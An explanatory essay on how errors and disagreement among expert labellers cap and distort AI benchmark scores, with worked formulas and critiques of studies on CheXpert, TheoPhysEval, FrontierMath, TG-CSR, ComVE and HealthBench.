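Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question with a right answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. One expert labels every scan and is right with probability b. A machine is right with probability a. Their errors are independent, so the machine is equally likely to misread a scan whether or not the expert misread it.

The machine gets a mark whenever it matches the label. This happens if both are right, which has probability ab. It also happens if both are wrong, because with only two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same. That has probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so:

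score = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Multiplying this out gives:

score = (1 − b) + (2b − 1)a

Each extra point of real accuracy adds 2b − 1 points to the score, where b is the expert's accuracy. If the expert is right 90% of the time, 2b − 1 is 0.8, so a real gap of ten points between two machines becomes a gap of eight points in their scores. If the expert is right half the time, 2b − 1 is zero and every machine scores 50%.

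A benchmark can also use the majority vote of three such experts. All three are right with probability 0.729 and exactly two with probability 0.243, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time and the factor rises to 0.944.

| True accuracy | Score against one expert | Score against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 78.3% |
| 90% | 82% | 87.8% |
| 100% | 90% | 97.2% |

Another expert who is also right 90% of the time belongs in the middle row. Two such experts agree on 82% of cases, while a perfect machine agrees with either of them on 90%.

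You can also work backwards from expert agreement to estimate a machine's true accuracy. If two equally good experts agree on 82% of cases, then b² + (1 − b)² = 0.82, where b is each expert's accuracy. The solution above one half is b = 0.9. A machine that scores 86% against one of them must then have a true accuracy of 95%. This estimate depends on the assumption that errors are independent.

When the answer is a number or a formula, a machine and an expert who are both wrong rarely give the same answer. If their errors are independent, the machine's score when graded against the expert's answers is about the product of their accuracies. With an expert who is 90% accurate, a perfect machine scores 90% and a machine that is 90% accurate scores about 81%.

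Label errors also make it harder to tell which of two machines is better. When the machines give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is marked correct, whether or not the label is right. The random variation in the difference between their scores therefore stays almost the same, while the expected difference shrinks to 80% of its true size. Detecting it equally reliably takes 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many cases. Using the majority of three labels reduces this to 1.1 times as many, but each case then needs three labels. A developer who only wants to know which machine is better, and who can easily find more cases, should spend the money on new cases with one label each. Measuring how accurate the labels are requires more than one label for at least some cases.

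### Machines that agree with experts more than experts do

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show that a machine can score higher than the level of agreement between annotators. Many researchers have treated that level as the highest score a machine can reach, a claim that Richie and colleagues found in well-cited papers and university lectures.

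In the first simulation, two annotators label items yes or no. Each item has a number x, and the probability that an annotator says yes rises with x. This probability is 50% when x is 0 and 73% when x is 1. A simple statistical model learns from 1,000 items, and each annotator labelled half of them. The annotators and the model then all label 100 new items.

Richie and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of a system's yes answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the true yes cases that it finds. Over 100 runs, the model's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, higher than the annotators' F1 of 0.58 against each other.

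When x is 1 for an item, two annotators both say yes 53% of the time and both say no 7% of the time, so they agree about 61% of the time. The model has learned that yes is the likelier answer and always gives it. Because it has no occasion noise, it matches each annotator 73% of the time, more often than they match each other.

In a second set of simulations, the annotators were more consistent, had different thresholds for saying yes, and used some information that was hidden from the model. A model that always gave its most likely answer still came out ahead in 26 of 27 settings. It lost when the annotators were very consistent, had identical thresholds and relied most on the hidden information. Different thresholds increased the model's lead because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

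These simulations favor the model, since its equation has nearly the same form as the one that generates the labels. But real systems have also scored above the agreement between annotators. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 such systems in six papers.

Researchers may replace a benchmark unnecessarily if they wrongly believe that machines have reached its ceiling. In 2015, researchers who study word meanings collected a new set of human ratings of word similarity, partly because they thought machines had reached the ceiling on the old ones. According to Richie and colleagues, the old ratings might still have been useful.

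### Scores on a scale

Many labels are scores on a scale, such as a severity rating or an essay grade, and researchers often report how well a machine's scores correlate with them. The limit on this correlation depends on the labels' reliability, which is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between the items scored.

Treat each label as a true value plus noise that has nothing to do with the true value or with the machine. The noise makes the labels more spread out but doesn't make them move with the machine's scores. The correlation therefore falls by the ratio of the true values' standard deviation to the labels' standard deviation, which is the square root of the reliability:

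correlation with label = correlation with true value × √reliability

A machine can agree with an expert's labels much better than a second expert does. A perfect machine has a correlation of 1 with the true values, so its correlation with the labels is the square root of the labels' reliability. If the reliability is 0.49, that correlation is 0.70. A second expert who is just as noisy as the first reaches only 0.49, because both experts' noise lowers the correlation.

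Averaging the scores of k experts leaves the true variance alone and divides the noise variance by k. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula, named after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown:

reliability of the average = k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability)

With five experts, 0.49 becomes 2.45/2.96, or 0.83, and a perfect machine's correlation with the average is 0.91.

The psychiatrists who graded chatbot replies are a harder case. Averaging three psychiatrists' grades raised the reliability from 0.27 to 0.53, as the formula predicts, so even a perfect grader would correlate only 0.73 with that average. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about 25 psychiatrists.

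Both formulas assume that the experts' errors are independent. Reliability comes from comparing experts with each other, so if they all overrate long essays, the calculation counts that shared preference as a real difference between essays. With enough experts, the calculated reliability approaches 1 even though the preference is still there.

### Errors that experts share

For yes-or-no cases, one more term covers shared errors:

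score = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) + 2c

Here c is how much more often the machine and the label are both right than they would be if their errors were independent. They are also both wrong more often by the same amount, so c counts twice.

If all the experts misread the same 10% of scans and read the rest correctly, a perfect machine scores 90%. A machine that reads every scan as the experts do has a true accuracy of 90% but scores 100% (a and b are both 0.9, and c is 0.09). The benchmark scores this machine ten points higher than the one that is always right. Adding more experts doesn't help, because they all give the same answers.

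Experts who work separately still tend to err on the same cases if some cases are harder than others. Suppose every expert is always right on half the scans and right 80% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is 90%, as before, but a majority of three is right only 94.8% of the time instead of 97.2%. Two experts also agree slightly more often, on 84% of the scans, so calculating their accuracy from their agreement would overestimate it slightly.

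This kind of mimicry shows up in real benchmarks. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers checked each one they were shown. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% and was about 6% for the standard test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

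Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 image-recognition models on the ImageNet pictures with wrong labels. The models that best matched the wrong labels did worst on the corrected ones. Larger models tended to reproduce the errors more, presumably because they had learned them from training data with the same kinds of mistakes. Across the whole test set, correcting the labels left the models' ranking largely unchanged because so few labels were wrong. But if the share of mislabelled pictures rose by 6%, the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50. The labels came from a partly automatic process and from crowd workers, so they are weak evidence of how often experts share an error.

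You can conclude very little from experts' agreement without assuming independence. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree can't both be completely right, while two who agree on everything could have any accuracy. If two experts disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy is at most 90%. It could be as low as 10%, because they might both be wrong on the other 80 questions. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that anyone who publishes a key based on disagreeing experts should report what the disagreements imply about the experts' accuracy. This would be useful, but it only limits how good the experts can be.

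*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats a machine's score against combined human labels as a lower bound on its true accuracy. The bound holds in the example above when errors are independent, because a machine with 90% accuracy scores 82%. It fails for the mimic, which has the same accuracy but scores 100%, so any such bound needs an assumption that rules the mimic out.

### The coin-toss model and 500 chest X-rays

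*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the correct answer as the one most of the reference experts give, without relying on a true answer. The share of experts who give it is p, so if three out of five radiologists see an enlarged heart, p is 0.6. The paper then treats another radiologist as having a 60% chance of giving the majority's answer. Over many cases with the same p, that radiologist's expected accuracy is p.

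On 100 cases where p is 0.6, a further radiologist has almost no chance of scoring 80% or more (about 1 in 60,000). If p is 0.9, the chance is 99%. F1 also depends on m, the share of cases where the majority says yes:

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

When p is 0.9, expected F1 is 0.90 if 50% of cases are positive, 0.64 if 10% are, and 0.15 if 1% are. A radiologist who almost always agrees with colleagues can therefore have a very low F1 for a rare disease, because even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than there are real cases.

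Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five reference radiologists had labelled 500 of the X-rays for various findings, and three other radiologists had read the same images. The researchers also tested four general-purpose AI models, all since superseded, on these images and split the results by how the reference radiologists had voted. The table gives accuracy against the reference radiologists' majority vote for three of the findings. Lung opacity is a cloudy area in the lung, and support devices include tubes and pacemakers.

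| Finding | Reference vote | X-rays | Coin-toss model | Further radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 to 2 | 142 | 60% | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| | 4 to 1 | 196 | 80% | 79% | 72% | 71% |
| | 5 to 0 | 162 | 97% | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| Lung opacity | 3 to 2 | 106 | 60% | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| | 4 to 1 | 125 | 80% | 83% | 82% | 79% |
| | 5 to 0 | 269 | 97% | 96% | 89% | 89% |
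| Support devices | 3 to 2 | 50 | 60% | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| | 4 to 1 | 105 | 80% | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| | 5 to 0 | 345 | 97% | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The coin-toss model predicts the additional radiologists' results fairly well. For unanimous votes it should predict 100%, but Elangovan and colleagues substitute 97%. Its largest error is on support devices with a vote of 4 to 1, where it predicts 80% and the radiologists scored 90%. Five votes give only a rough estimate of what radiologists in general would say. Perhaps nearly all of them would see these devices, and one of the five missed them by mistake.

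Elangovan and colleagues go too far when they apply the limit to "any classifier". They write that if p is about 0.6, the expected accuracy is 60% for a person or a machine. This holds only if the person or machine answers like a randomly chosen expert. A machine that has learned which answer most experts prefer can do better by always giving that answer.

For example, take a set of X-rays where in each case 60% of all radiologists would give one answer and 40% the other. A panel of five will side with the more popular answer 68% of the time, so a machine that always gives that answer scores 68%. A typical radiologist scores 54%. With a panel of 101, the machine would score about 98% and the radiologist about 60%. The radiologist's limit comes from the disagreement itself, but the machine's limit comes mostly from the small size of the panel. (Both scores measure how well they match professional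 opinion, which may be wrong.)

Another dataset that Elangovan and colleagues analysed, in which five annotators said whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, provides weak evidence of this. On 1,507 pairs where only three annotators agreed, the language model Mistral Large matched the majority 64% of the time. The coin-toss model predicts 60%, with a standard error of 1.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The effect is small, though, and the other three language models scored between 54% and 61%.

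Elangovan and colleagues sensibly want researchers to report results separately for each level of expert agreement, because contested cases don't separate good readers from bad ones well. On support devices, the radiologists beat Gemini 3 by 26 points when the reference vote was unanimous, but by only 5 points when it was 3 to 2.

Splitting the results by expert agreement can also mislead. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists' overall F1 was 0.68 and Gemini 3's was 0.66, so they look about equal. On the unanimous cases, the scores were 0.70 and 0.35, and the researchers take this as the real difference. But those scores depend on only six X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, out of 162. The accuracy gap on the same 162 X-rays was 7 points, about the same as the 6-point gap overall. Unanimous cases also tend to be easy, or ones where everybody makes the same mistake, so a benchmark made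 only of them wouldn't test the cases where doctors most need help.

### When the answer can be checked

If anyone competent can check the answer to a question, they can show that a machine was right when its answer differs from the experts'. The experts' errors then limit the machine's score only until someone corrects them.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Every problem has a numerical answer that is hard to guess, such as the time at which a quantity reaches zero. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 right.

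Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the physicists had corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. If Chandra and colleagues had kept the original answer key, the benchmark would have counted the experts' errors against Astra.

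The one remaining failure was a problem that none of the five systems solved. It asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution plays somewhat on the question's wording. Two other questions didn't fully specify their conventions, so the researchers accepted more than one answer.

The final key may still contain errors. Researchers tend to look hardest at the answers where the machine and the key differ, so they can miss an error that both share. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely. Astra also ran only once on each problem, so its score might differ slightly on another run.

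Even a benchmark with checkable answers can contain many errors if the answers aren't checked properly. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the FrontierMath benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, originally had mathematicians review each problem. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Of the 350 problems, the group corrected 135 and removed 12.

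If each of those errors had made the reference answer wrong, a perfect machine would have scored 58% on the old version. The real effect was probably smaller, since some corrections may not have changed the answer. Still, the second reviewers apparently missed most of the errors that the later review found, so two mathematicians who both approve a solution may have overlooked the same step.

The broadest evidence on wrong answer keys in physics comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Physicists examined 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks, nearly all of them by the model GPT-5.6 Sol. They attributed only 19 to mistakes by the model. In 194 cases the question or its reference answer was defective, and in 95 the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is equal.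 One defective question asked for an energy without saying which of two conventions to use, and the two answers differ by a factor of four.

Physicists audited the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of hard academic questions, and the model's score on them rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections. This increase overstates what the audit established, because the physicists examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. They removed 86 of the 202 physics questions as defective. Removing 86 questions on which a model scores nothing would by itself raise 47.3% to about 82%. Defective questions stayed in if the model's answer happened to match the key.

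The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and other condensed matter, is more convincing because the physicists checked every question. They repaired 29 and removed one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the repairs still involved judgement, but here the physicists couldn't raise the score just by removing questions the model got wrong.

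An answer key can be wrong even when a computer program generates it. RuleArena Tax is a benchmark of tax calculations, and its program left out a rule that one line on the tax form can't fall below zero. When *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) added the rule, 27 of the 300 reference answers changed.

### Signs that a benchmark has reached its limit

An AI system that agrees with experts as closely as they agree with each other may not have reached the limit of what the benchmark can measure. A score that has stopped rising doesn't prove that the system has reached it either, because progress may have stalled for other reasons.

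More direct evidence comes from the cases where the machine and the key disagree. Fresh experts can look at both answers without knowing which is which. If errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, the machine is right in this share of the disputes:

a(1 − b) / (a(1 − b) + b(1 − a))

When the machine and the answer key are equally accurate, the machine is right in half of their disagreements. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the key 90%, the machine is right in 92% of them. If the machine is right in more than half, the key is less accurate than the machine it is supposed to grade. This was clearly true of the original TheoPhysEval key, since Astra was right in all but one of their disagreements.

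The fresh experts should also look at a random sample of cases where the machine and the key agree. Otherwise, a machine that merely mimics the key could pass this test. Fresh experts who were trained in the same way as the original ones may share their errors, which only a measured outcome or a proof can reveal.

Another approach is to estimate the highest score that the labels allow and compare it with the leading system's score. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) does this by simulating the truth and the predictions, and concludes that a common dataset for detecting controversial topics could no longer measure improvement. The paper warns that a machine that outscores a reasonable model of a human may just be learning the noise in the dataset. It may also have learned what most people would say, as in the simulations by Richie and colleagues.

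A second, independent panel of experts could help to show why one machine scores higher than another. If the higher-scoring machine loses its advantage when the new panel labels the same cases, the advantage probably came from quirks of the first panel. If it keeps its advantage, it has learned something that experts in general share, which may be knowledge or a common mistake.

The size of the benchmark matters too. If labels are 90% accurate and errors are independent, a perfect machine would score 90% on average, and a machine with 99% accuracy would score 89.2%. On 1,000 cases, the standard error of each score is about one percentage point. A machine that scores 89% could therefore be perfect, and the benchmark can't show whether there is anything left to improve. More cases or better labels would help, unless the remaining errors are ones that all the experts share.

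## What noise audits of AI benchmarks have found

How much label errors damage a benchmark depends on how much its labellers disagree, and most benchmarks have too few published labels to measure that disagreement. Two studies have measured it with Kahneman's framework, one on everyday common sense and the other on doctors' grades of chatbot replies.

A noise audit measures how much judges disagree, whereas the reviews of physics and mathematics benchmarks searched for wrong answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also searched for wrong answers, and it sorted the bad labels it found into three groups. The most common came from how a benchmark was built. For example, RM-Bench tests whether a model can pick the better of two replies. It sometimes pairs a "good" reply that had to be very short with a detailed reply containing a planted flaw, and the brevity can be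 a worse fault than the planted flaw. The second group were errors inherited from older benchmarks, and the third belonged to questions with no single best answer. A noise audit should detect the third group but could easily miss the first two, because new judges might all agree with each other and contradict the answer key.

### Two benchmarks of common sense

Kejriwal and colleagues believed theirs was the first noise audit of a set of AI benchmarks. They began in a laboratory setting with TG-CSR, a benchmark about four everyday situations, such as a camping trip. One question is how long it might take to set up a small tent, and the possible answers include one hour and nine days. Three PhD students and three of the study's own researchers labelled 2,379 prompts. In one format they rated how well each answer fitted the question, from 1 to 4, and in the other they marked statements true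 or false. Kejriwal and colleagues then turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels, counting 3 and 4 as yes.

In a more realistic setting, 244 paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 2,000 sentences from a benchmark called ComVE. Each worker saw one sentence at a time, such as "He drinks milk" or "He drinks apple", and called it plausible or implausible. Five workers judged each sentence. They were unanimous on 1,249 sentences, split 4 to 1 on 497, and split 3 to 2 on 254. For example, they disagreed on a sentence about a dog playing volleyball.

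Kejriwal and colleagues reported that pattern noise was much larger than level noise in both settings, and that the crowd workers were about as noisy as the laboratory group. Both conclusions are roughly right, but several of the figures used to support them don't measure noise.

### What their formulas measure

Kejriwal and colleagues also proposed a modified measure of pattern noise, because their original formulas count real differences between cases as noise. To compute it, they take the standard deviation of the labels on each prompt, and then the standard deviation of those values.

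The modified measure is correctly zero when everybody agrees on every prompt, but it is also zero when every prompt splits 3 to 3, the worst disagreement six people can have. Kejriwal and colleagues mention that uniform disagreement would give a low value, but treat it as an extreme case. The problem also appears in their own data. The votes on ComVE give a modified pattern noise of about 0.21. Deleting the 1,249 unanimous sentences leaves a set that is far more contested on average, yet the measure falls to 0.04.

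Their modified system noise adds the square of this number to the level noise variance and a residual. The residual is the variance left after removing the differences between annotators' averages and between prompts' averages. When everyone labels every prompt, the residual is already the whole pattern noise variance, so the modified system noise counts some of the disagreement twice. They also describe the residual as roughly equal to the level noise, but the residual, about 0.06, is a variance and the level noise is a standard deviation. The residual's square root is about 0.25, several times the level noise in most of the datasets.

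The published figures are detailed enough to correct this. The table gives the range over TG-CSR's eight datasets (four situations in two formats), on a scale where labels are 0 or 1:

| | Published (modified formulas) | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | 0.02–0.16 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Pattern noise | 0.22–0.23 | 0.22–0.27 |
| System noise | 0.33–0.36 | 0.25–0.28 |

So the published system noise is about a third too high. Two annotators picked at random from the six would disagree on 15% to 19% of the prompts, and two random crowd workers would disagree on about 18% of the ComVE sentences. After correction, the two settings are still similar, and pattern noise still dominates in the laboratory. Chance-corrected agreement on TG-CSR is between 0.61 and 0.68.

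The level noise on ComVE is less trustworthy because the average worker judged only 41 of the 2,000 sentences. Half of the 2,000 came from the plausible side of a pair, so a worker who happened to get more of those would look lenient. Even if all the workers had identical standards, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 with 41 sentences each, and 0.05 with 100. Kejriwal and colleagues found that level noise fell below 0.05 once they dropped enough of the workers with few labels. Chance would produce about the same result, so it isn't good evidence that the busier workers had more similar standards.

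Level noise was also lower in the true-or-false format in three of the four situations. The largest drop, from 0.16 to 0.05, was on questions about bad weather. This may be partly because a rating of 2 meant "not sure" but counted as a no, which would make a hesitant annotator look strict. The recalculated system noise hardly differs between the formats.

### How much the scores moved

Kejriwal and colleagues also studied how noise affects the scores of people and machines. They compared each TG-CSR annotator's answers with the most common answers of the other five, and the annotators usually scored above 85%. They report that noise can change such scores by almost 10 percentage points.

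This figure seems to come from the width of the confidence intervals, which mostly extended 3 to 5 points either way. But the intervals are wide mainly because each dataset has only a few hundred questions, and they would be this wide even with a perfect answer key. Someone who gets 90% of 300 questions right has a margin of error of 3.4 points, and someone who gets 85% of 224 right has one of 4.7.

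For ChatGPT, Kejriwal and colleagues drew 100 ComVE sentences at each level of agreement and scored the system against two keys, the crowd's majority vote and the labels released with the benchmark:

| Crowd's vote | Sentences in ComVE | Score against the crowd | Score against the released labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1,249 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 to 1 | 497 | 90% | 86% |
| 3 to 2 | 254 | 70% | 76% |

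The paper's abstract reports a shift of more than 4 points, but the shifts on contested sentences go in opposite directions. Weighting the three groups by their size in ComVE gives ChatGPT almost the same estimated overall score against the crowd (90.6%) as against the released labels (90.4%). The choice of labels might still matter when comparing two systems less than a point apart, as the leading systems on some commonsense leaderboards were.

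The drop on contested sentences is much larger and appears with both keys. It supports Kejriwal and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every label so that others can see which questions people disagreed about. *TG-CSR* (Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues, 2023) already provides all the individual labels, with an anonymous code for each annotator.

Those labels could also give a rough estimate of occasion noise, because the same six people answered nearly the same questions in both formats. The estimate would be how often each person's answer changed. It would probably be too high, because the different wording would cause some of the changes, unless the annotators remembered their earlier answers.

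### Physicians' grades on HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. A language model normally grades the chatbots' replies against a list of criteria, and OpenAI collected physicians' grades to check the model's grading. Disagreement between the physicians therefore makes it harder to tell whether the model grades well, but doesn't directly lower a chatbot's score.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these grades from 186 physicians. Each grade is a yes or no on whether a reply meets one of 34 criteria, which cover matters such as emergency referrals. The grades span 29,511 cases, each a reply paired with a criterion, and 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. The physicians passed the reply 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

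Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that allows some physicians to be stricter than others and some criteria to be harder to meet. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in grades, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was explained by neither.

The 2.4% is level noise, far less than the 21% of the variance it accounted for among the federal judges who sentenced the same 16 defendants. Retraining the strictest and most lenient physicians would reduce disagreement very little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

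### How much of the residual is noise

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% as pattern noise and occasion noise combined, but their model has no term for the individual case. If one reply tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and another recommends rest, every physician might pass the first and fail the second. The model would put that difference in the residual, although the physicians agreed on both replies.

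Other figures in the paper let us separate the two. Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that two physicians grading the same case disagree with a probability of 0.220. If a share p of physicians would pass a reply, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance of their yes-or-no grades is half that, p(1 − p). The average variance within a case is therefore 0.110. The total variance of the grades is 0.1807, so noise makes up about 61% of it.

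| Source of variance | Published share | Recalculated share |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness of physicians (level noise) | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Difficulty of criteria | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Other differences between cases | Included in the residual | About 23% |
| Pattern and occasion noise | Included in the residual | About 58% |
| Residual | 81.8% | |

The right-hand column is calculated from the published figures and doesn't appear in the paper. It implies that over a quarter of the residual isn't noise, because it comes from differences between replies, and the physicians tended to agree on those differences.

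With a pass rate of 77.0%, two grades picked at random would differ 35.4% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians differed 22.0% of the time, which is 38% less, so their chance-corrected agreement is about 0.38. This is much lower than on TG-CSR, even though the raw disagreement rates are fairly close, because physicians who pass most replies will often agree by chance.

The clinicians in HealthBench were about as reliable as those in another study of medical AI, who used a rating scale. The recalculated reliability between clinicians is about 0.38 for HealthBench, and the other study found 0.43. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast the 0.43 with their own figure of 2.4%, but the two aren't comparable because the 2.4% measures level noise.

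The main conclusion of the paper survives. Physicians disagreed mostly about particular cases, and strictness explains only about 4% of the noise.

### Missing information and medical ambiguity

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to use features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion to predict which cases physicians would disagree about. Given one case with a disagreement and one without, their best model using such features would pick out the one with the disagreement about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on a language model's representations of the full text were no better than guessing.

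The small number of graders may partly explain why their disagreements are hard to predict. If 80% of all physicians would pass a reply, two chosen at random will agree about it 68% of the time. Many contested cases therefore look unanimous, and even someone who knew exactly what share of physicians would pass each reply couldn't predict the disagreements very well.

One factor did make a clear difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the users' messages by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Some messages lacked information that the user could have supplied or were ambiguously phrased, which Borgohain and Mariathas call reducible uncertainty. Others raised questions on which medicine itself is unsettled. The disagreement rates over 8,526 cases were:

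| Uncertainty in the user's message | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Real medical ambiguity made no difference, possibly because the physicians were grading replies. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can easily agree that a reply was honest about the uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that they agree about medicine.

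Borgohain and Mariathas infer that filling in the missing information would reduce disagreement. This is plausible, and a second set of labels supports it, with 35.3% disagreement when a message lacked enough context and 25.8% when it had enough. But these comparisons are between different messages, which physicians may have graded on different criteria. Criteria about whether a reply asks for more context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30.0%, and they are presumably most common where context is missing. An experiment could settle this by adding the missing facts to half of the messages and keeping the criteria the same. The reduction in disagreement might still be modest, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

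### Experts who judge the same case twice

No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the 58% is occasion noise. Few language researchers measure how well annotators agree with themselves, and Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) urge more of them to do so in *Consistency is Key*.

Noise audits of AI benchmarks have found very different amounts of noise, depending on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a specialist marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The documents are so formulaic that the same phrases recurred weeks or months later, and the specialist marked them up again with no record of the earlier decisions. The two decisions matched more than 99% of the time. The paper notes that repeated phrases are the easiest to mark up consistently, so this figure is an upper limit on the specialist's consistency across the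 whole collection.

An expert in one study was much less consistent at interpreting text than at dividing it into segments. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), the expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption", then repeated the task twice, with between five weeks and ten months separating the rounds. Chance-corrected agreement between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 on where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 on their functions. Unfamiliarity with the seven categories can't be the reason, because the expert had invented them. But the categories had no definitions, which left a lot of room for the expert to change their mind.

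An expert can also be consistent when rating overall quality but not when identifying specific faults. Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026), in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, asked two professionals to rate descriptions of film scenes for blind viewers, one in German and one in Italian. Some scenes appeared twice. The raters' agreement with their own earlier ratings was 0.80 and 0.72 for overall quality, but only 0.04 for one specific fault, a gap in the context. A benchmark based on such ratings could have fairly stable overall scores even if the raters would list quite different faults on another day.

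*Disambiguating sentiment annotation* found no sign that more detailed instructions make people more consistent, though the researchers had expected them to. In the study, 106 people judged the feeling expressed in 72 items and judged them again a week later. Those with minimal instructions repeated their first answer 80% of the time, and those with detailed instructions 77%, a difference that could be due to chance.

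People can change their answers because they have learned, so not every change is noise. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label the same texts before and after a long labelling task to see how their competence developed. If they get better at the task, comparing the two rounds will overstate their occasion noise. A third round would help to tell learning from noise. Changes due to learning should mostly go in one direction and become rarer, while noise should keep moving answers back and forth.

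The choice of which cases to repeat also affects the results. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their second scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. But the researchers had deliberately included texts on which the two had strongly disagreed. Some of those disagreements would have been due to chance and unlikely to recur, so the scores would have moved closer together even if the annotators had not converged on a shared standard. Repeating a random sample avoids this problem.

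### What an audit needs

An audit can separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise only if several experts judge the same cases and each expert judges at least some of them again. Rios and colleagues had repeat judgements but only one expert per language. The Italian rater found more errors than the German one, even in descriptions written by professionals, but we can't tell whether the Italian descriptions were worse or the rater was stricter.

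The opposite design is more common. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians independently rated the answers to a shared core of 200 questions, and two of them rated each of another 3,600. The core is large enough to separate level noise from pattern noise, but it has no repeat ratings by the same physician. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians. This is a good test of whether another panel would score the systems the same way, but it doesn't measure how noisy the individual physicians are.

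*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes the full design for language models that rate answers, in which every model rates every answer several times. The same arithmetic works for people. For yes-or-no grades, the occasion noise variance is half the rate at which experts change their answers when they grade the same case again. Subtracting the occasion and level noise variances from the variance within cases gives the stable pattern noise variance.

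If the HealthBench physicians regraded their cases and changed 10% of their grades, the occasion noise variance would be 0.050. The total variance within cases is 0.110, and level noise accounts for 0.004 of it, so 0.056 would be left for stable pattern noise. If they changed 21% of their grades, almost nothing would be left for stable pattern noise, and nearly all of their disagreement would come from occasion noise.

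Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might be 20% to 40% of their residual, which would mean that physicians change about 6% to 12% of their grades. They base this on a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. Pathologists who first diagnosed atypia, meaning abnormal cells that aren't cancer, repeated that diagnosis only 53% of the time. Atypia is unusually hard to diagnose, so the estimate is little more than a guess when applied to HealthBench.

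Measuring how often physicians change their own grades would take little extra grading. If they regraded 1,000 randomly chosen cases and changed 10% of their grades, the margin of error on that rate would be about 2 percentage points. The regrading would add less than 2% to the number of grades OpenAI has already collected. The repeated cases should come weeks later, mixed in with new ones.

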